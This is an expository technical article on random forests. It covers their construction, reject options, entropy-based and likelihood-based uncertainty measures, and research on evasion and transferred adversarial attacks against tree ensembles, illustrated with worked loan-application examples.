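# Uncertainty and novelty detection as defences for random forests against unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

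## What is a random forest, and what kinds of input should it refuse to judge?

A random forest is a machine-learning model that classifies inputs by combining the answers of many decision trees. Each tree learns from its own random sample of past examples, and each split in a tree uses one of a few randomly chosen features, the measured quantities that describe an input. Leo Breiman gave the method its standard form in *Random Forests* (2001), which defined it as a collection of randomised trees that each cast one vote for a class.

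A random forest returns a class for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data or one altered to cause a misclassification. The forest's uncertainty, which shows for example when its trees disagree, can help identify such inputs. Novelty detection can also help, by scoring how much an input differs from the training data.

Random forests are best suited to tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported AI uses. Gradient boosting is a related method that builds trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors. Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and decision trees. In security, forests help to detect phishing sites and hostile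 network traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, describes tree ensembles as the strongest and most widely used option for network flows, which are numerical summaries of single connections. Forests are also a common baseline for judging other models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, rate newer models against a forest with default settings. Their benchmark excludes data whose distribution shifts between training and use, so a high rank on it doesn't show that a model handles unfamiliar inputs well.

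### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests. A bank might train one on records of past loans, each labelled "repay" or "default", with features such as missed payments, years of credit history and the size of the loan relative to income. The tree might first test whether the applicant has missed fewer than two payments and, if so, whether the loan is below 40% of annual income. An applicant who passes both tests reaches a leaf, the end point of that path. If 20 past applicants reached this leaf during training and 18 of them repaid, the leaf predicts "repay" with a probability of 0.9 for every later applicant who reaches it.

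At each node, the training algorithm picks the test that best separates the classes, then repeats the procedure on the two resulting groups. A single deep tree built this way tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A forest averages many such trees. Averaging helps only if the trees make different mistakes, so training uses two sources of randomness to vary them.

The first is bootstrap sampling. For each tree, the algorithm draws *n* times with replacement from the *n* training examples, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/*n*)^*n*, which approaches 0.37 as *n* grows. Breiman notes that each tree misses about a third of the examples, and uses these to estimate the forest's error without a separate test set.

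At each split, a random forest considers only a random subset of the features. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the default subset size is the square root of the number of features, so with 16 features each split has four candidates. Without this restriction, one strongly predictive feature, such as missed payments, would sit at the top of nearly every tree, and the trees would tend to make the same mistakes.

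Breiman proved a bound that shows why this matters:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here *s*, the strength, is the correct class's average lead in vote share over the most popular wrong class, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the trees. With a strength of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2, the bound is 36%, and halving the correlation lowers it to 18%. Breiman calls the bound loose, and real forests do much better. On a letter-recognition dataset, the forest misclassified 3.5% of test cases, while its individual trees misclassified an estimated 19.8%.

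Two ways to combine the trees are common. Breiman's forest counts votes, and the vote share of a class is the fraction of trees that predict it. The scikit-learn library averages the leaf probabilities instead. The table applies both rules to two invented applicants and a forest of five trees.

| Tree | Applicant A: probability of repayment | Vote | Applicant B: probability of repayment | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
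| 1 | 0.90 | repay | 0.55 | repay |
| 2 | 0.80 | repay | 0.55 | repay |
| 3 | 0.40 | default | 0.10 | default |
| 4 | 0.70 | repay | 0.55 | repay |
| 5 | 0.90 | repay | 0.10 | default |
| Forest | mean 0.74 | repay, 4 of 5 | mean 0.37 | repay, 3 of 5 |

The two rules agree for applicant A but not for applicant B, where a bare majority of trees vote "repay" but two trees give "default" such a high probability that the average favours "default". The difference disappears when every leaf contains training examples of only one class, because each tree's probability is then 0 or 1 and the average equals the vote share.

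Neither rule can output "none of the above". Every test has two branches, so every input reaches some leaf in every tree. An income a thousand times larger than any in the bank's records takes the same branches as the largest recorded income, and the trees may well all give the same answer.

### Four kinds of problematic input

Applicant B is an ambiguous input, near the boundary between the classes. Perhaps half of people with these figures repay and the rest default. More records would help the bank estimate that fraction more accurately, but they would not show whether this applicant will repay.

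An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or population than the training data. If the bank's records cover only salaried employees, an application from a farmer whose whole income arrives in one month is out-of-distribution. The farmer will either repay or default, so the labels still make sense, but the forest has no data on how the features relate to the outcome for people like this.

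Sometimes the correct class is missing altogether. An application under an invented identity belongs in a class called "fraud", so a forest trained to predict only "repay" or "default" will be wrong whichever it returns. The problem is milder when an existing class is broad enough to include the unfamiliar input. Zaro trained forests to separate harmless network traffic from attacks, leaving one family of attacks out of the training data each time. The forests could still classify the omitted family as "attack", but with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 100% for known families to an average of 76.2% for the six families left out.

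Detection varied widely around that average. The forest caught every flow from distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target, probably because these attacks resemble the simpler floods that remained in the training data. It caught an average of 48% of port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services, but the rate was above 80% in two runs and below 26% in the other three, although only the random seed had changed. A new class can therefore lie close to a known one or far from all of them, and whether the forest detects it can depend on how the training data were sampled.

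An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it. Doing this at prediction time is also called evasion. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, by Devos, Perini and colleagues, defines an evasion attack as taking a correctly classified example *x* and constructing a nearby example *x̃*, with a distance ‖*x̃* − *x*‖ below some small ε, that the ensemble misclassifies. In the loan case, an applicant who is likely to default misstates a figure, and enough trees switch their vote to "repay" to change the forest's prediction.

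However, a slightly altered input is adversarial only if its true class has stayed the same. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out that changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature but also changes the real risk. A forest that changes its answer in response is working correctly.

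The four cases can overlap. Devos and colleagues distinguish low-confidence attacks, which leave the predicted probability close to 0.5, from high-confidence ones. A low-confidence attack therefore looks like an ambiguous input. An altered application with a combination of figures that no real applicant would have is both unfamiliar and adversarial. But the cases don't always overlap, since the farmer's application may receive five votes out of five, and a fraudster may copy the figures of an ordinary customer. The in-distribution attack is the hardest to catch. It is an adversarial input whose feature values, taken together, are as common as those of ordinary data. If it also wins a clear majority of the votes, both a check of the votes and a novelty test may miss it.

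Success on one kind of input is also poor evidence that a forest will succeed on another. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks in place of new ones. The forest still detected 99.7% of the altered attacks under the strongest realistic alteration tested, over 23 percentage points above its detection rate for attack families absent from training. The altered flows stayed near examples the forest had learned from, unlike many flows from the new families.

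### What an attacker knows and may change

An attacker may know the model's features, its training data, its trees and their thresholds, and whether a detector is in use. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker has complete, limited or no knowledge of the model. Even an attacker with no knowledge may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers, or build a substitute model, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

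An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs inputs to evade it as well as fool the classifier. Tests against attackers who are unaware of a defence are therefore likely to overstate how well it works. The review calls for testing attacks on both defended and undefended models, and for using adaptive attacks that take the specific defence into account.

Attackers are limited by which features they can change, as well as by what they know. A loan applicant can misstate their income but can't easily misstate a date of birth that the bank checks. Some features also depend on others. For example, total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts, and a simple check will catch an application where it doesn't. Zaro let the attacker alter 42 of 82 network features, because attackers control what their own machines send and when, but not how the victim replies.

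These limits on what the attacker can change can matter more than the choice of model, and a forest's robustness figure means little without them. Within these limits, an exact search showed that at least 99.8% of the attack flows it examined could not evade the forest through changes that at most roughly double a typical feature. Zaro had not expected this and suggests, but has not verified, that many of the forest's splits rely on features the attacker cannot control. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports much weaker robustness. A forest with 95% accuracy on unaltered sites had a median evasion cost of 2, on a scale where some changes to a single feature count as 1, and three other types of model had the same median. Successful evasions relied on a small set of low-cost, influential features.

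### The reject option

A reject option is a rule that lets a model withhold a prediction and pass the input on for other treatment, such as review by a loan officer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most of the work on it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. In its simplest form the rule compares a confidence score *r(x)* with a threshold *t*:

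$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } r(x) < t \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *h(x)* is the model's ordinary prediction. If the score is the largest vote share and the threshold is 0.7, the bank's forest answers for applicant A, at 0.8, and passes applicant B, at 0.6, to a loan officer.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives two grounds for rejecting an input, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the relation between features and class, for example because the classes overlap. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training examples. The survey lists gaps in the training data, broken sensors, change over time and adversarial inputs as sources of novelty.

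Rejecting an input as ambiguous requires different information from rejecting it as novel. Vote shares measure how the trees split, so they can be used to detect ambiguity. Detecting novelty requires some measure of where the training data lie, and the survey lists decision trees among the models that ordinarily do not provide one. A common remedy is a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before classification, though the leaves an input reaches can also be used for comparison. The farmer's application is a natural case for novelty rejection. Adversarial inputs are not a separate ground for rejection, so a reject option stops one only if the alteration has left it ambiguous or unfamiliar.

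### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of ten inputs a suspicion score. Six inputs are ordinary, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. Four are attacks, with scores of 0.25, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The bank withholds a prediction whenever the score exceeds a threshold. For simplicity, assume the forest classifies all six ordinary inputs correctly and all four attacks wrongly.

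The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Coverage is the share of all inputs that still receive a prediction.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
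| 0.22 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Without rejection, the forest would be right six times out of ten. Each lower threshold makes the remaining predictions more accurate but leaves more work for the loan officers. The bottom row has perfect accuracy, but the forest answers only three applications in ten.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a detector separates attacks from ordinary inputs, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has four attacks and six ordinary inputs, which make 24 pairs. The attack with a score of 0.25 scores above three ordinary inputs, the one with 0.60 scores above five, and the other two score above all six. The attack therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of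 0.83.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be of little practical use. Zaro also tested an isolation forest, an anomaly detector made of random trees, which was trained only on harmless traffic. Its average AUC over the six attack families was 0.88, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms it caught 10.5% of the attacks. Harmless traffic includes a long tail of odd connections. Most attacks scored above the bulk of harmless traffic but below that tail, so they didn't reach the threshold.

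## Why can a forest be confident and wrong?

A reject option based on vote share catches an error only if the trees disagree on the input's class. A large majority can vote for the wrong class for two reasons. A forest's outermost leaves cover inputs at any distance from the training data, so an input unlike any training example can still receive a unanimous vote. The trees also tend to split a feature at similar values, so a small change to an input can switch many votes at once.

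### Boxes that extend without limit

Each test on the path to a leaf sets an upper or lower limit on one feature, and together these limits define a box in the feature space. A tree's boxes fill that space without overlapping, so every possible input falls into exactly one of them. Dey, LeVine and colleagues point out in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (2022) that the predicted probability is constant throughout a box. A leaf that gives "repay" a probability of 0.9 therefore does so for every new applicant who reaches it, even one who has little in common with the past applicants in that leaf.

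Many boxes are open on one or more sides. A forest that tests a feature against *K* different thresholds divides it into *K* + 1 intervals, and the highest interval has no upper end. Training never puts a threshold above the largest value in the training data, because every example would then fall on the same side. Values far above the training data therefore share an interval with the highest values in it. A box also has no limit in either direction on features that its path doesn't test, which are most of the features when the data has many. For example, a path of 22 tests through data with 784 features leaves at least 762 of them unlimited.

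Suppose a bank's forest uses only annual income, in thousands of pounds, and the incomes in its training data run from 0 to 80. Everyone above 40 repaid and everyone below 40 defaulted. Each of the 100 trees splits at or near 40, and the leaf above the split is pure, meaning that it holds examples of only one class. An applicant with an income of 70 gets 100 votes for "repay". If a clerk enters an income of £10,000 as 10,000 instead of 10, that applicant also gets 100 votes for "repay", because 10,000 is above every split. The correct entry would get 100 votes for "default". The vote share for the mistyped income is 1.0, the same as for an income of 70, so no threshold on the vote share can reject the mistyped income and accept the income of 70.

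A range check on each feature would catch this typing error, but it would miss an unfamiliar combination of values that are each within range. Such a combination can also land in pure leaves.

Dey and colleagues showed the effect on simulated data with two classes and two features. They generated points inside a square running from −1 to 1 in each direction, then examined the models' probabilities over a square twice as wide. Forests were overconfident in the outer region, and so were neural networks. The proposed remedy for forests keeps the boxes but replaces the constant in each one with a bell-shaped density curve, so that the estimated density *f̂_k* of each class falls towards zero away from the data. A small constant δ is then enough to control what happens far out:

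$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{(\hat f_k(x) + \delta)\,\pi_k}{\sum_i (\hat f_i(x) + \delta)\,\pi_i}$$

Here π_k is the share of class *k* in the training data. Close to the data, δ is too small to matter. Far from the data, only δ remains and it cancels, so the probability becomes π_k. If 60% of past applicants repaid, the mistyped income would get a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. But the experiments covered only low-dimensional data, and densities become much harder to estimate as the number of features grows.

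### Small changes that cross many thresholds

A tree's answer is constant inside each box but can change abruptly at the edge. If the edges lie in different places in different trees, averaging smooths the jumps. This works less well where one feature has a clear best split, because trees trained on overlapping samples of the same data tend to put a threshold at nearly the same value.

Suppose that 60 of 100 trees split on an applicant's years in their current job, with thresholds between 4.9 and 5.1, and that each switches from "default" to "repay" above its threshold. Of the other 40 trees, 30 vote "repay" and 10 vote "default" regardless of time in the job. The vote share for "repay" then rises from 0.30 at 4.8 years to 0.90 at 5.2 years, so about five extra months turn a 70% majority for "default" into a 90% majority for "repay". If the 60 thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 20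 years, the same change would switch only one or two trees and raise the vote share by at most 0.02.

The trees disagree only in a narrow zone between the two majorities. If their thresholds are spaced evenly from 4.9 to 5.1 years, a rule that rejects any majority below 0.7 withholds predictions only between 4.9 and about 5.03 years, a range of roughly seven weeks. An applicant who overstates their time in the job by five months can skip over it.

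### The nearest misclassified input

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found a way to measure exactly how small a change is enough to alter a tree ensemble's answer. Most earlier research on evasion had concerned models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks. For an input *x*, the problem is to find

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

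where *c* is the class that the model predicts and *d* is a measure of distance. There are infinitely many candidates for *x′*, but all values of a feature between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same leaves, so only a finite number of cases matter. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard form of optimisation in which some variables can take only whole values. The variables represent the outcomes of the tests and the leaves reached, and the constraints ensure that these are consistent with one another. A general-purpose solver then finds the smallest distance.

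The solution also guarantees that no smaller change, by the same measure, can alter the answer. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but the solver handled ordinary forests and boosted trees.

The experiment measured distance in four ways. If one pixel of an image changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the number of changed features is 2, the total change is 0.7, the straight-line distance is 0.5 and the largest single change is 0.4.

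Kantchelian and colleagues compared models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each. A forest of 80 trees misclassified 0.20% of the test images, and a boosted model of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25%. A neural network also misclassified 0.25%, and two linear classifiers misclassified 1.5% each. The researchers then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the nearest misclassified version of each. The forest and the boosted trees were the least robust on all four measures, despite their low error rates.

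The distances for the tree ensembles and the linear classifiers are exact minimums. Those for the neural network, and for a support vector machine that appeared to be the hardest to evade, are only the smallest that an approximate search could find, so these two models may be less robust than they look. But the tree ensembles also did worse than the linear classifiers, whose distances are exact too.

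The result covers one pair of digits, and every pixel could change independently. Zaro's exact search on network traffic, where an attacker controls only some of the features, found that almost no attack flows could evade the forest. A forest can misclassify points very close to an input and still be hard to evade if an attacker cannot reach those points.

The forest tends to be unsure at the nearest misclassified point. The programme that finds this point requires only a change of class, so the point usually lies just across the boundary, where the votes are almost evenly split. A check on the vote share could flag such an input. An attacker who wants a large majority for the wrong class generally has to move the input further, and how much further depends on how closely the trees' thresholds are spaced.

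In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), Cascioli, Devos and colleagues suggest that some parts of an ensemble are far more sensitive than others, so crossing a few thresholds there changes the prediction sharply. They used the same integer programme to produce 10,000 adversarial inputs for each of two datasets, MNIST and a collection of web spam, and counted how often each feature changed. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial inputs. This fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the counts don't measure how many thresholds each change crossed.

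Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make the boosted trees more robust, using a method called adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, the method makes an altered copy of every training image, with at most 28 pixels changed, and trains the tree on the originals and copies together. Across 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million altered images. Its error on ordinary test images fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, and attacks that changed only a few pixels became much harder.

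On the other three measures of distance, the hardened model was less robust than the original. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, even after a day, so its distances are again only the smallest found. The true minimums may be smaller, which makes the losses more certain than the gain. A defence that trains on one kind of alteration can therefore leave a model more exposed to others. The method also relies on building trees one after another, each in response to the current model's weaknesses, which a random forest does not do.

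### Attacks that transfer from other models

An attacker can find inputs that a forest misclassifies without having access to the forest. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025) built adversarial inputs against nine models for tabular data and tested each set on the other models. The attacker had full access to the source model, but could only alter an input within a fixed distance budget and had to respect the rules of the data, such as relationships between features. The table shows the results for the random forest on three datasets. RLN, STG, VIME and TabNet are neural networks designed for tables, and TabICL is a large pre-trained model of the kind the study mainly examined.

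| Model the inputs were built against | Loan applications | Phishing web addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered inputs) | 64.6% | 95.9% | 49.3% |
| The forest itself | 27.5% | 48.3% | 11.0% |
| VIME | 6.5% | 80.5% | 42.6% |
| RLN | 7.8% | 76.3% | 46.9% |
| TabNet | 28.1% | 87.5% | 11.9% |
| TabICL | 34.8% | 86.5% | 27.7% |
| STG | 55.4% | 78.4% | 47.2% |

These figures, which Djilani and colleagues call robust accuracy, measure the model's recall for the positive class rather than its accuracy over all inputs. The researchers attacked only test cases from that class and counted the share that the model still assigned to it. The starting figure of 64.6% means that the forest already missed more than a third of positive loan cases before any attack.

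On the loan data, the forest's recall fell to 7.8% on inputs built against RLN but only to 55.4% on inputs built against STG. STG's own recall fell only from 66.0% to 52.6%, so many of those inputs had failed even against STG. But an attack that works on its source model may not transfer as well to the forest. For example, the attack reduced TabNet's recall to 0.3%, while the same inputs left the forest's at 28.1%. The most damaging source model also differed between datasets, and no transferred attack on phishing addresses brought the forest's recall below 76.3%.

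On the loan data, the direct attack had full access to the forest's trees but left it with 27.5% recall, while the best transferred attack left it with 6.5%. One likely reason is that half of the direct attack's method follows the slope of a model's output. A forest's output is flat inside each box and jumps at the edges, so it has no slope to follow, and the attack could use only its other half, a general search. The transferred inputs obeyed the same budget and rules, so the forest's recall under the worst permitted attack is at most 6.5%, and the direct test overstated its robustness.

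The study recorded the class the forest predicted but not its vote share, so it cannot show whether the trees agreed on the altered applications or whether a reject option would have stopped them.

### Can trees express epistemic uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant data, so it should be high for inputs unlike the training data. In an ensemble, it usually appears as disagreement between the members. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap or noise in the classes, and it appears within each member's prediction, for example when a leaf holds examples of both classes.

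Kanazawa (2025), in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, argues that random forests and boosted trees are poorly suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty because the way trees are built makes them extrapolate badly. The mistyped income, on which all 100 trees agree, is an example. But Kanazawa makes the argument only briefly, while reviewing earlier work, and doesn't test it.

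In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) tested whether an ensemble's uncertainty was higher for out-of-distribution inputs than for ordinary ones. They studied ordinal classification, where the classes have a natural order, such as credit ratings from "poor" to "excellent". For each of 23 datasets, they trained an ensemble of ten boosted-tree models and tested it on out-of-distribution inputs whose numerical values came from an unrelated dataset about songs. They then repeated the test with ensembles of neural networks. The table summarises their results for scores based on entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes.

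| | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty: mean AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Epistemic uncertainty: AUC above 0.5 | 20 of 23 datasets | 18 of 23 datasets |
| Aleatoric uncertainty: mean AUC | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty: AUC above 0.5 | 16 of 23 datasets | 0 of 23 datasets |

The trees' epistemic uncertainty was about as good a signal as the networks', which contradicts the strong form of the claim. Trees can disagree about an unfamiliar input if it combines values that rarely occurred together in training. If an applicant has a very high income but started work last week, trees that split mainly on income may vote "repay" while those that split mainly on time in the job vote "default".

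The larger difference is in aleatoric uncertainty. The networks gave unfamiliar inputs very clear-cut predictions. Haas and Hüllermeier presume that the trees more often sent such inputs to mixed leaves, which hold examples of several classes and so give less decisive predictions, but they did not report what the leaves contained. Unfamiliar inputs also did not score higher on every dataset. On ESL and LEV, the AUC for aleatoric uncertainty was 0.08 and 0.12, so the ordinary input had the higher score in about nine pairs out of ten. An unfamiliar input takes on the uncertainty of whichever leaves it reaches. If the leaf above an income of 40 had contained 60% repayers and 40% defaulters, the mistyped income would have looked ambiguous instead of certain.

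These results come from boosted trees and carry over to random forests only in part. Each of the ten ensemble members was a complete boosted model, whereas a forest's uncertainty usually comes from comparing single trees. But both kinds of model give constant predictions within each box. Once a feature has passed its last threshold, increasing it further doesn't change which leaves an input reaches, so any uncertainty score calculated from those leaves also stays the same, whether it is high or low.

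This limit comes from storing a constant in each leaf. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes removing it by also giving each leaf a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. For an input close to a leaf's training examples, the prediction is essentially their average. As the input moves away, the prediction shifts smoothly towards that of the Gaussian process and its variance increases.

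## How is a forest's uncertainty measured?

Most measures of a forest's uncertainty use only the leaves an input reaches. Some compare the trees' predicted probabilities, and others also count the training examples in each leaf. The most common measure uses entropy to divide a forest's total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

### The entropy decomposition

With two classes, and *p* as the probability of "repay", the entropy of a prediction is

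$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and it rises to 1 when *p* is 0.5. For a forest whose *M* trees give the probabilities *p*₁ to *p_M*, with average *p̄*, the three quantities are

$$\text{total} = H(\bar p), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}$$

The decomposition treats each tree as a plausible model of the data. Disagreement between the trees raises the entropy of the combined prediction but doesn't affect the average of their individual entropies. The epistemic part is zero when every tree gives the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. It equals the mutual information between the class and the choice of tree, which is how much uncertainty about the class would fall, on average, if we knew which tree was correct.

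Researchers first developed this approach for neural networks, and Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) applied it to forests in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*. The table shows three simple cases and applicant B, for whom the five trees gave repayment probabilities of 0.55, 0.55, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.10.

| Trees' probabilities of repayment | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
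| Every tree gives 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Half give 0 and half give 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Every tree gives 0.99, far from the training data | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Applicant B | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 whether every tree predicts 0.5 or the trees split evenly between 0 and 1, so only the decomposition distinguishes the two cases. However, the decomposition does not detect that the input far from the data is unfamiliar, because every tree predicts 0.99 for it.

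### What happens when every leaf is pure

By default, scikit-learn grows each tree until its leaves are pure, if the features allow it. Every *p_i* is then 0 or 1, so every tree has zero entropy and the aleatoric uncertainty is zero for every input. The total and epistemic uncertainty both equal *H(v)*, where *v* is the vote share for "repay".

This function falls steadily as *v* moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Majorities of 60%, 80% and 95% have epistemic uncertainties of 0.97, 0.72 and 0.29. With two classes and pure leaves, ranking inputs from highest to lowest epistemic uncertainty therefore gives the same order as ranking them from the narrowest majority to the widest. Any threshold on one score has an equivalent on the other that rejects the same inputs, and the two scores have the same AUC.

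Replacing entropy with another formula doesn't help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) obtains the same three-part division from other loss functions, including the Brier loss, which squares the errors in the predicted probabilities, and the zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers. With pure leaves, the epistemic part is 2*v*(1 − *v*) for the Brier loss and one minus the largest vote share for the zero-one loss. Both give the same ranking as entropy, as does mutual agreement analysis, an attack detector based on how evenly the votes split.

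With three or more classes, entropy and the largest vote share can rank the uncertainty of two votes differently. A vote of 60%, 20% and 20% is less uncertain than a vote of 50%, 50% and 0% when measured by largest share, but more uncertain when measured by entropy (1.37 compared with 1).

Pure leaves also make the decomposition count noise as missing knowledge. Suppose half the people with a certain set of figures repay. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until it has separated the repayers from the defaulters, so a new applicant with these figures ends up in a leaf with one or the other more or less by chance. The trees' votes split about evenly, and the decomposition gives an epistemic uncertainty near 1 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0. More data would not change this, because the new examples would be mixed too.

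### Depth limits and smoothed leaves

A depth limit stops a tree before all its leaves are pure. A tree limited to depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, and one limited to depth 10 has at most 1,024. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) used 100 trees of depth 4 on a wine dataset, while Shaker and Hüllermeier used 50 trees of depth 10. In the noisy example, a shallow tree would keep the repayers and defaulters together and predict about 0.5, so the uncertainty would count as aleatoric. For the same applicant and records, the uncertainty can therefore count as either kind, depending on the depth limit. Shaker and Hüllermeier acknowledge that such settings affect the estimates and call for a thorough investigation.

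They also smooth the probabilities in each leaf. For a leaf with *n* training examples, of which *n_y* belong to class *y*, and a problem with *K* classes, the estimate is

$$p(y) = \frac{n_y + 1}{n + K}$$

This amounts to adding one imaginary example of each class. A leaf with a single repayer then gives "repay" a probability of 2/3 instead of 1, while a leaf with 98 repayers and no defaulters gives 0.99. Small leaves no longer produce extreme predictions, so an input that reaches them has higher total uncertainty.

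However, the extra uncertainty is counted as aleatoric when it should be epistemic. Suppose half the trees send an applicant to leaves holding only repayers and half to leaves holding only defaulters. If each leaf holds 98 examples, the aleatoric part is 0.08 and the epistemic part is 0.92. If each leaf holds one example, the figures are reversed. Having less data lowers the epistemic uncertainty, although by definition it should raise it. With smoothed leaves, total uncertainty is the safer score for a reject option because it is high in both cases.

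### Relative likelihood

Shaker and Hüllermeier's second measure takes account of how much data a leaf holds. Suppose a leaf contains *a* repayers and *b* defaulters. The true repayment rate θ among such applicants could be anything from 0 to 1, but some rates fit the leaf's data better than others. The relative likelihood compares each rate with the best-fitting one, which is the observed rate *a*/(*a* + *b*):

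$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{\theta^a (1-\theta)^b}{\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^a \left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^b}$$

The next step is to work out how much support each class has:

$$\pi_{\text{repay}} = \max_\theta \min\big(\pi(\theta),\, 2\theta - 1\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{default}} = \max_\theta \min\big(\pi(\theta),\, 1 - 2\theta\big)$$

Support for "repay" is high only if some rate both fits the data and clearly favours repayment. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two classes' supports, so it is high when some rates that fit the data clearly favour repayment and others clearly favour the other class. Aleatoric uncertainty is one minus the larger support, so it is high when no rate that fits the data clearly favours either class.

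For a leaf with one repayer and no defaulters, π(θ) is θ. A rate of 1 gives "repay" full support. Support for "default" is highest at a rate of 1/3, where the relative likelihood and the lead of "default" over "repay" are both 1/3. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore 1/3 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0. The table compares this measure with the entropy of the smoothed estimate for five leaves.

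| Leaf's training examples | Entropy of smoothed estimate | Relative likelihood: epistemic | Relative likelihood: aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 repaid | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 20 repaid | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 repaid, 1 defaulted | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 repaid, 10 defaulted | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 100 repaid, 100 defaulted | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The entropy is 1 for every evenly mixed leaf, however many examples it contains. With relative likelihood, the uncertainty shifts from epistemic to aleatoric as examples accumulate, as it should by definition.

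But the forest's score is the average of its trees' scores, so disagreement between trees doesn't affect it. If half the trees place an applicant in leaves with 20 repayers and half in leaves with 20 defaulters, every tree has an epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty of almost zero, and so does the forest. The entropy measure would give this applicant a high epistemic uncertainty. The mistyped income of 10,000 also gets an epistemic uncertainty close to zero if the leaves it shares with ordinary high earners contain many training examples.

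### Accuracy when the forest may abstain

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested both measures with accuracy-rejection curves. The forest withholds its most uncertain predictions, and the curve plots its accuracy on the rest against the share of inputs rejected. The curve rises if the uncertainty score is useful and stays flat if rejection is random.

They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30% and averaged the results over 100 random divisions. They show curves for two medical datasets, spect and diabetes, and report very similar results for others. Accuracy rose steadily with both measures, and neither was systematically better. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both worked well as grounds for rejection. The forests performed about as well as a small neural network that made 50 predictions for each input, with a different random set of connections removed each time.

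These results support using forest uncertainty to catch ordinary errors, but they don't show that either measure separates the two kinds of uncertainty correctly. A score that mixed the two kinds together could produce the same curves, since both lead to errors. The test inputs also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the experiment did not cover unfamiliar inputs.

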